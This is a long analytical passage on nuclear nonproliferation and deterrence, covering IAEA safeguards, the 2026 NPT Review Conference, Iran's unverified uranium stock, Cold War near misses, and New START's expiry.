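Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the typical error in its yearly material balance is 1 percent, or 80 kg. The balance will rarely be zero even if the operator is honest. If inspectors want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they can raise an alarm only when more than about 130 kg seems to be missing. They would then have a 95 percent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a calculation of this kind in 1990.

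The Agency reduces the problem by taking stock more often, stationing inspectors in large plants and watching the places where material could leave. But the kind of ambiguous shortfall that the board of consultants had feared still occurs. In 2003 Japan reported a cumulative gap of 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai plant over about 25 years, and later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. Few people thought Japan had stolen it.

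Enrichment creates a different difficulty because most of the work of making bomb material is the same as that of making reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If a plant could keep all 7 uranium-235 atoms, the following numbers of uranium-238 atoms would remain at each stage.

| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Uranium-238 atoms left |
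|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 993 |
| 4.5% | Power reactor | 149 |
| 20% | Research reactor | 28 |
| 60% | No usual civilian power use | 5 |
| 90% | Weapon | 1 |

Making weapons-grade uranium requires removing 992 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium. A country that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already removed 844 of them, and at 60 percent enrichment it has only about four left to remove. Inspectors can accurately measure how far the enrichment has gone, but the country may still be only weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

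### Plants that nobody declared

Until the 1990s, inspectors under the NPT mostly checked what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program, some of it in buildings near those the IAEA visited regularly. The Iraqis had used electromagnetic separation, a method from wartime Oak Ridge that was described in published documents but was so inefficient that Western intelligence had not been looking for it. The board of consultants had worried that inspectors would miss a new process, but the one they missed in Iraq had been known for decades.

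North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had once separated a small amount of plutonium. Inspectors measured the products of radioactive decay in samples and found that it had done so several times. When the Agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium program but later broke down. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, so the failure was mainly in the response to it.

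The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help find undeclared nuclear work. A country that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can visit other locations at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 130 countries have brought it into force.

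This record only partly supports the board's 1946 verdict that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. The board was right about hidden plants and about governments that build up a capability legally and then refuse access. It was too pessimistic about routine inspection. It cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, roughly the number the IAEA employs for the whole world. Most governments have tolerated foreign inspectors for decades without the constant bribery and obstruction the board expected.

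Part of the reason is that nuclear plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspecting them reveals little about anything else. The task is also easier than in 1946 because the NPT does not require the great powers to disarm first. A country that cheats and builds a few bombs still faces others with hundreds or thousands, so R, the least inspection that reassures the other side, is lower.

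### Export rules and shared fuel

India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the main nuclear exporters to set common rules. They met in London from 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published guidelines in 1978 on what a buyer must promise before it gets a reactor or sensitive equipment. After the discoveries in Iraq, they added goods that also have ordinary industrial uses and made inspection of all a buyer's nuclear material a normal condition of major sales. In 2008 they exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from this condition.

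The rules slow a program and make it more expensive, and attempts to evade them can give warning. They worked poorly against the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. His associates later sold equipment or designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya. A centrifuge plant can be far smaller than the Oak Ridge plants and uses much less electricity, so the spread of centrifuges also made one of the signs of secret enrichment that the board had counted on less reliable.

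Several people have tried to revive a modest version of the Authority for enrichment and plutonium separation. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director, proposed that countries do this work only in plants under multinational control. Governments without their own enrichment or separation plants were reluctant to give up a right that others would keep, much as the Soviet Union had distrusted a monopoly run by a Western majority.

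The IAEA has a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the core of one large power reactor. The uranium was delivered in 2019. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, contributed about $150 million. A country in good standing can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons, and it does not have to renounce enrichment to qualify. The bank removes one plausible justification for building a national enrichment plant, but few countries needed it because the commercial market had been reliable enough.

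The proposed Authority and the present regime compare as follows.

| Function | Authority proposed in 1946 | Nonproliferation regime |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore | The board wanted an international monopoly of mining; Baruch accepted control | Governments and companies mine it; full safeguards start after refining |
| Enrichment | Authority only | National and commercial plants, open to inspection |
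| Reactors and plutonium separation | Authority runs dangerous plants and licenses safer reactors | National and commercial plants, open to inspection |
| Inspection | Supports ownership | The main means of control |
| Punishment | The board left it to governments; Baruch wanted penalties without a veto | The IAEA reports to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
| Existing arsenals | Given up at the end of the transition | Five recognized arsenals stay, with a promise to negotiate |

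### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the prospect of 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s. Four countries had the bomb then, and nine have it in 2026: the five the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

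Forecasts like Kennedy's relied heavily on how many countries would be able to build a bomb. That number grew, but most of those countries did not build one. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that countries that had joined the NPT were substantially less likely to pursue a bomb. They tried to account for the fact that countries with little interest in a bomb are more likely to join, though such a correction is hard to get right. The treaty plausibly helps an undecided government refrain, because its neighbors' promises make a bomb less urgent and inspectors make a secret program riskier.

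The historian Francis Gavin gives more weight to American power. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) he describes a long American effort to stop other countries from getting the bomb, through alliances, arms sales, sanctions, sabotage and threats of force as well as treaties. South Korea and Taiwan fit this account well. Both depended on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed both to stop work that could have led to a bomb. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down the reactor at the center of a renewed effort. But the United States did not press equally hard everywhere. It came to tolerate Israel's arsenal, and in the 1980s it put Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan ahead of stopping Pakistan's bomb.

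The Soviet Union usually wanted the same thing. Coe and Vaynman argued in a 2015 article that the regime came from collusion between the superpowers, each of which helped restrain its own friends. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and the two governments, with others, pressed South Africa not to test. A country found it much harder to play one superpower against the other when both opposed its bomb.

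Many governments also decided that a bomb was not worth having. Sweden, which had a capable program and no formal alliance, dropped its plans in the 1960s after its officers began to doubt that spending money on a bomb would improve its defense. But low demand is hard to treat as a separate explanation, because the other causes affect it. A West German or Japanese leader who trusted American protection or expected sanctions had less reason to want a bomb.

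Pressure and guarantees seem to explain best why the rich American allies on the lists of the 1960s stayed non-nuclear, though no one can test this by observing the same period without the treaty. The treaty probably did more to reassure the many countries that were never close to a bomb, and it gave the great powers a legal basis for acting against the few countries that were close.

### Guarantees in place of national bombs

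About thirty countries rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This guarantee, called extended deterrence, limits the number of nuclear states by giving countries a substitute for nuclear weapons of their own.

The regime depends in part on American guarantees to allies. Deterring an attack on an ally is more demanding than deterring one on the guarantor's own territory, because the ally has to believe that the United States would risk its own cities for it. Charles de Gaulle, president of France from 1959, asked whether an American president would trade New York for Paris, and France kept its own arsenal. West Germany, with more Soviet troops near its border, accepted the guarantee and foreign forces on its soil.

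The guarantees also complicate the NPT's promise of disarmament. If the United States gave up its arsenal while threats remained, some allies might build their own nuclear weapons. Yet states outside the alliances can reasonably object that they keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons while others rely on them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters in May 2026 that nuclear powers were wrong to assume nonproliferation would last without disarmament, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

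A political assurance is weaker than a guarantee of defense. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Ukraine had never had full operational control of those warheads, so it could not simply have kept a working deterrent. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a larger scale in 2022, which made such promises less attractive to other states.

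### The Review Conference of 2026

The NPT has 191 parties, which normally meet every five years to review it. Their four-week conference in New York ended on May 22, 2026, without an agreed final document. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired it, prepared four drafts but did not put the last one forward because he saw there was no consensus.

The most important dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted that the text criticize Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

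The draft had already lost much of its substance. According to the UN account, passages were missing or weaker on the urgency of disarmament, on promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and on a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Language on nuclear sharing and extended deterrence was also gone, along with all mention of North Korea. The last draft put more emphasis on dialogue and avoiding misunderstandings.

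This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed final document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that a single regional issue blocked agreement each time, and argues that these conferences should not focus on such issues. Several earlier conferences had also failed to agree on a document, and the treaty stayed in force. A lack of consensus among 191 governments is a poor measure of whether they still comply with the treaty. But Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime," and the next conference is not due until 2031.

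### Iran after the attacks

Iran is the harder test of the system. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully on questions about undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

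Inspections partly resumed, and by November inspectors had visited many of the sites that the bombing had spared, the IAEA (2025) reported. On November 20, the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran ended the arrangement for the inspectors' return the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and verification stopped once more. Of the 22 facilities Iran has declared, inspectors reached only those at the Bushehr power plant in the following months, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

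The most serious gap concerns highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 percent when the first attack began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The Agency should check such material monthly but has been unable to do so since June 2025. The Agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

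Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

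On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes an Iranian spokesman who blamed the attacks for the alleged non-compliance. The attacks explain why Iran first lost its inspectors, but they don't explain the Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which came before them. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a statement published by the UK Government, the four Western governments behind the resolution argued that they had waited more than a year and that no technical or safety reason still kept inspectors out.

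In November, Iran said it could not discuss renewed monitoring while the American president threatened further attacks. It also asked the Agency to protect confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's program. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report carried by Naharnet, adds that Iran still promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed.

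This is close to the inspection problem of 1946. A government that expects an air raid has reason to keep inspectors away from its uranium even if it does not intend to build a bomb, and one that does intend to can give the same reason. The attacks reduced S, the inspection Iran would safely allow, and the unexplained stock raised R. The attacks also destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, so Iran may have less of the machinery it would need for a bomb, while other countries know less about its material. Nobody outside Iran can say how these effects balance.

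Iran has not left the NPT. In November 2026 the chairman of a parliamentary committee said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

### North Korea and the allies

North Korea expelled its last IAEA inspectors in 2009, and the Agency now monitors the country's nuclear plants largely by satellite. Outside researchers estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads. The Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions after North Korea's tests, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the panel that monitored them. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto for this kind of case, though sanctions had not stopped North Korea from building weapons even while the great powers agreed on them.

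North Korea's arsenal has made many South Koreans want nuclear weapons of their own. Polls have repeatedly found more than 70 percent in favor, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that the country might build them if the threat grew. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning.

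In Europe, doubts about American protection have led mainly to talk of other guarantors. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss how France's arsenal might protect its allies. Britain and France agreed that July to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. A French or British guarantee would keep the number of nuclear states at nine, but France or Britain would have to persuade allies to trust a guarantee backed by a much smaller arsenal than the American one.

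Some allies could move quickly toward nuclear weapons if they changed their minds. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, about a thousand significant quantities, all of it under IAEA safeguards. South Korea has many reactors but no commercial plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korea doing both for peaceful uses.

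## How safe deterrence has been, from 1962 to the present

Even with the nonproliferation regime, the countries that have nuclear weapons still rely on deterrence to restrain one another. The strongest evidence for deterrence, which grew up in place of international control, is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fairly dangerous system could also go eighty years without a disaster. The dangerous episodes in that period give some idea of how much room for error there was.

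### The submarine B-59

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. By the end of the month, the United States had discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island, and its navy was hunting the submarines. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) notes that the Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. The submarine crews were working in extreme heat, and their equipment kept breaking down.

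On October 27 American destroyers found the submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the submarine commanders later said it never reached them. B-59 had nearly exhausted its batteries and surfaced that night. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff. Searchlights blinded them, aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters overhead, and by Arkhipov's account the Americans fired more than 300 cannon shells around the boat.

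Savitsky apparently thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so he could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

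That version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. None of the men who said that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo had seen the exchange on the tower. Savitsky died before the story came out. Arkhipov spoke about it publicly only once, in 1997, and was angry that a journalist had revealed it. He said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived and taken the attack for war, but he never said that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit, told the journalist that Savitsky gave the order earlier, while the boat was still underwater.

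Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, went beyond the evidence in 2002 when he told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," a remark printed in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. The crew might have refused or failed to fire, and Kennedy might not have answered the loss of a few ships with an attack on the Soviet Union. But the incident took place on the most dangerous day of the crisis. Whatever the exact sequence of events, neither government knew what was happening on the submarine, and Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had no part in how the incident ended.

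### The false alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command center, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he did so because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars had detected nothing.

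Petrov was right, and it took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers made the assessment. But he may not have personally prevented a nuclear war, as the popular story claims, because the Soviet Union was probably not going to launch its missiles on a satellite warning alone. Its forces were mainly organized to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. At least three more command centers would have assessed the alarm, ending with the General Staff. On a warning alone, the leadership would probably have done no more than issue a preliminary command that made a later launch possible. Specialists who hold this view think the Soviet Union would not have launched any missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. But nobody can be certain what frightened leaders would have done that autumn, when relations with the United States were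 very bad.

The United States had similar failures. In November 1979 a training exercise got into the live warning computers and looked like a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Officers compared the warnings with data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

A false alarm caused by a computer error could start a war if leaders think they will lose their missiles unless they launch within minutes. Leaders who trust their forces to survive an attack can wait it out.

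### What eighty years without nuclear war show

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through eighty years without one is

(1 − p)^80

The last column of the table shows the result for a risk of 0.1 percent divided by the result for each other rate. This ratio measures how strongly eighty peaceful years favor the lower rate.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of eighty years without one | Factor favoring 0.1% over this rate |
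|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1 |
| 1% | 45% | 2.1 |
| 2% | 20% | 4.6 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 56 |

The record is good evidence against a risk as high as 5 percent a year, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. Someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about two-thirds, and would need about 330 years of peace in total to favor it by twenty to one. Someone who initially favored 1 percent by ten to one should still favor it by nearly five to one.

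If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one in the next eighty years is about 8 percent; at 1 percent a year, it is about 55 percent.

The risk has surely varied from year to year. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If 1962 carried a one-in-three risk and each of the other 79 years carried 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving all 80 years would be about 62 percent. A steady risk of 0.6 percent a year gives almost the same figure. We therefore cannot tell from the peaceful record whether the world ran a small risk continuously or a very large one in a single year.

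The number of near misses is only a limited guide to how safe deterrence has been. Ten serious incidents would all end peacefully about 90 percent of the time if each had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, and about 35 percent of the time if each had a 10 percent chance. An optimist can also cite the same ten incidents as proof that the safeguards worked.

There is a further difficulty, because only survivors can examine the record. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anybody alive to study the subject would find that there had been no nuclear war, whether the annual risk had been 0.1 percent or 2 percent. Most possible nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the problem is one of degree. Let S be the chance of eighty peaceful years and f the fraction of people who would be left to look back after a war. The chance that a person who is around to look sees a peaceful record is then

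S / (S + f × (1 − S))

If f is 1, the record favors 0.1 percent over 2 percent by the factor of 4.6 in the table. The factor drops to about 2.9 if f is one-half, and to about 1.4 if f is one-tenth. On this reasoning, the record is decent evidence about limited nuclear wars, which many historians would have survived, but poor evidence about the worst ones.

Philosophers disagree about this correction. Some argue that a person's own existence is also evidence, since a safer world is more likely to contain people eighty years on. Counting that evidence restores the original factor. But that factor was modest, so the correction makes little practical difference. The absence of nuclear war rules out the highest estimates of the risk and leaves a wide range possible.

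### Why there was no major war

The record alone is weak evidence of how safe deterrence has been, so estimates of the risk depend heavily on why the great powers avoided war. If the cause was strong and lasting, the lower estimates are more plausible.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave deterrence most of the credit for the absence of war between the superpowers. In his 1981 essay *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that leaders become cautious when they cannot be sure of destroying all of the other side's weapons, because the possible loss is so large and so easy to foresee. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, who popularized the phrase "the long peace", agreed that nuclear weapons mattered, but he also credited the simplicity of a world with two great powers, reconnaissance satellites, and the superpowers' habit of leaving each other's spheres of influence alone.

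The Cuban crisis is good evidence for deterrence. In *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, a review of a book by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Craig and Amadae (2021) note that the United States made major concessions over Berlin and Cuba despite its massive nuclear superiority. After Cuba, both governments avoided direct showdowns. Lieber and Press had objected that countries do attack nuclear powers: China fought the United States in Korea, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Craig and Amadae reply that the theory claims only that nuclear powers will not wage major war on one another. Their reply is fair, but it means that the theory has been tested on only a few pairs of countries.

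Deterrence cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where its opponent had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a taboo that made nuclear weapons seem illegitimate, whatever their military value. She traces its growth through records of American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. American leaders also had practical reasons to hold back, such as a shortage of suitable targets and fear of how the Soviet Union or American allies would react, and the influence of these reasons is hard to separate from that of the taboo. Surveys published in 2013 found that many Americans would support a nuclear strike if they thought it would work better than a conventional one, so the taboo may be weaker among the public than among officials.

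John Mueller, also a political scientist, thinks nuclear weapons made little difference. He argued that by 1945 the rich countries had already learned that major war was ruinous, and that both superpowers had done well out of the peace and had no wish to fight for more. He compared nuclear and conventional war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and a fifth-floor one. The first is worse, but people content with life will avoid both. However, countries should have learned the same lesson from the First World War, and they still fought the Second. Mueller answers that the Second World War in Europe depended on Hitler. He may be right, but then peace depends on no similar leader coming to power.

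McNamara, who was in office during the Cuban crisis, said decades later that luck had prevented nuclear war. This is compatible with the other explanations, since leaders may have been frightened and reluctant to fight, as Waltz and Mueller suppose, while crews and computers under their command still came close to starting a war. Deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to start a war, and it protects much less against a captain who thinks one has already begun.

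All four explanations probably contain some truth. Mueller's view casts the most doubt on the choice made after 1946, because if major war was unlikely anyway, the two countries risked accidents for a benefit they mostly had already.

### Was retaliation ever secure?

By the early 1970s, both superpowers had missiles in silos and submarines. Lieber and Press dispute the view, found in most accounts, that this solved the problem of surviving a first strike. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, they explain that countries protect their nuclear forces by hardening them, hiding them or building a lot of them, and argue that all three methods are becoming less effective.

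Hardened silos depended on the attacker's poor accuracy for their protection. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos and every shot was independent, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two would survive today.

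Better sensors are making nuclear forces harder to hide. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, along with faster data processing. Submarines were never completely safe either. During some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The superpowers have also cut their arsenals so much since the Cold War that numbers give less protection. Lieber and Press warn that further cuts could be dangerous because they would leave an attacker with fewer targets.

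In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues that the United States spent the last part of the Cold War seeking nuclear superiority because many American leaders did not believe the stalemate was permanent and thought their country's better technology could shift it. Jervis had thought mutual retaliation was secure, which would have left the superpowers little reason to go on competing.

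In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. If those submarines are safe, no country can disarm the United States, however accurate its missiles. Their objection leaves open whether Russian, Chinese or North Korean forces are safe from the United States, which is where Lieber and Press see the greatest danger. Lieber and Press accept that a country can still protect its arsenal, and they expect powerful countries to do so.

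Others take what *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* calls the optimistic view, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker would have to trust an untested plan. The attacker's estimate that two silos would survive assumes that shots fail independently, but a flaw in guidance or in the target list could spare dozens at once. The Cuban crisis supports the optimists, since Kennedy was very cautious even though the Soviet long-range force was small and exposed.

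Craig and Amadae accept the technical claims for the sake of argument and question what the arms race proves. A government may pursue a policy for decades without a good strategic reason. The United States refused to recognize communist China for thirty years and fought in Vietnam for a decade before dropping both policies. They also distinguish the military planners who wrote plans to win a nuclear war from the presidents who avoided one. They point out that President Jimmy Carter was not responding to any new Soviet capability when, in 1980, he signed Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to being able to fight a nuclear war.

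This is a good answer to the claim that arms competition proves retaliation was insecure. It is less reassuring about safety, because the other side has to judge a country by what it builds. Soviet planners could not know whether more accurate American missiles came from strategy or domestic politics. A weaker country that fears losing its nuclear forces may also decide to use them early. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports the concern that this fear gives small nuclear states reason to "go early and go massively."

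At least from the late 1960s, the ability to retaliate was probably secure enough to deter any leader who was not already desperate, but less secure than deterrence theory required. Because of the remaining doubts, the two countries kept building weapons and kept some of their missiles ready to launch within minutes.

### The end of New START

New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total (The Signal, *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires*, 2026). It expired on February 5, 2026. The previous September, Russian President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits for a year. President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’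 Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. American officials want a new agreement to include China and to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China says the United States and Russia must cut their arsenals first. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three presidents, meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), in the December issue, reports that there were still no negotiations in any format.

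The end of New START does not by itself threaten the ability of the United States or Russia to retaliate. Both can now load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which would put silos at greater risk but would not make submarines easier to find. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia might be able to add warheads faster. The loss of information may matter more, because the treaty's declarations gave each side official figures on the other's deployed forces. Each now has to rely on its own intelligence and may plan for the worst.

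### Arsenals and China's build-up

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all Russian or American. The table gives the approximate stockpiles; the American and British figures follow from the published totals.

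| Country | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 |
| China | 620 |
| France | 290 |
| Britain | 225 |
| India | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 |
| Israel | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 |

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year, partly because Kristensen and Korda revised their estimate for Russia.

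China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country. It has loaded more than a hundred missiles into three new silo fields and has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It kept its warheads separate from its missiles for decades, but it may now have up to 34 deployed. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would still have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States.

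China's build-up should make its ability to retaliate more secure, because an attacker would have many more silos to destroy. By the reasoning of the 1960s, that is stabilizing. But China is also building an early-warning system and moving toward keeping missiles ready to launch before an attack arrives. The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions before retaliating limited the danger of the false alarm in 1983, and China may be giving up a similar safeguard. Advocates of a larger American arsenal cite the Chinese silos as a reason to deploy more warheads.

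### Missile defense and detection

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Trump administration now plans a missile defense system called Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. Like the defenses that worried McNamara, it would work best against the few missiles left after a first strike, so China and North Korea have more to fear from it than Russia does. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of each stockpile, China would have about 62 warheads left and Russia about 440.

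Russia is developing weapons to get around American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, which it says flew 14,000 kilometers in an October 2025 test. North Korea is testing maneuverable missiles for the same purpose. Golden Dome may therefore do more to spur new weapons than to improve security, as Soviet defenses did in the 1960s.

Aircraft on open airfields, whose vulnerability Wohlstetter studied in the 1950s, have become cheaper to attack. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy or damage several Russian strategic bombers at their bases. Russia had about 67 bombers before the attacks and about 60 afterwards, and it scattered many of them among other airfields. It still has its missiles and submarines, so its ability to retaliate was never in doubt. A month earlier, India had used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani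 air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. India and Pakistan took care to limit the fighting, but a country with fewer weapons could easily mistake such strikes for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

For the largest powers, the main question is whether submarines will stay hidden. Sensors and data processing keep improving, but navies keep their results secret, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how easily submarines can be found. The nuclear powers' spending suggests that they still trust submarines. The United States is building at least twelve new ones and Britain four, Russia received its eighth Borei-class boat in 2025, and China is adding to its six. Small fleets leave less margin for delays. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and because it has been slow to refit its old boats and finish the new ones, patrols that lasted 60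 to 70 days in the 1970s now last 150 to 200.

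## Whether the Atomic Development Authority would have been safer

The Atomic Development Authority never existed, so it has no operating record to set against deterrence's eighty years of false alarms and narrow escapes. Comparing that record with the plan's intentions would unfairly favor the Authority. But the plan's success depended on its planners' beliefs, most of which later events have tested.

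| Assumption of 1946 | What happened | Effect on the case for the Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can defend cities against atomic attack | Held | Little, since deterrence starts from the same fact |
| No country can keep a monopoly of the bomb | Held; the American monopoly lasted four years | Strengthens it, because the United States had less to give up than it thought |
| Terror does not restrain governments | Failed, so far | Weakens it, because rival arsenals have not led to atomic war |
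| Uranium is indispensable | Held, but ore is more common than the board expected | Strengthens it, though less than the board hoped |
| Fusion is remote | Failed for bombs, held for power stations | Weakens it, because a few hidden bombs could do far more damage |
| Denaturing helps | Partly held; it works for uranium but poorly for plutonium | Weakens it, because some "safe" reactors would have held usable material |
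| Inspection alone fails | Partly held | Weakens it, because inspectors did better than the board expected |
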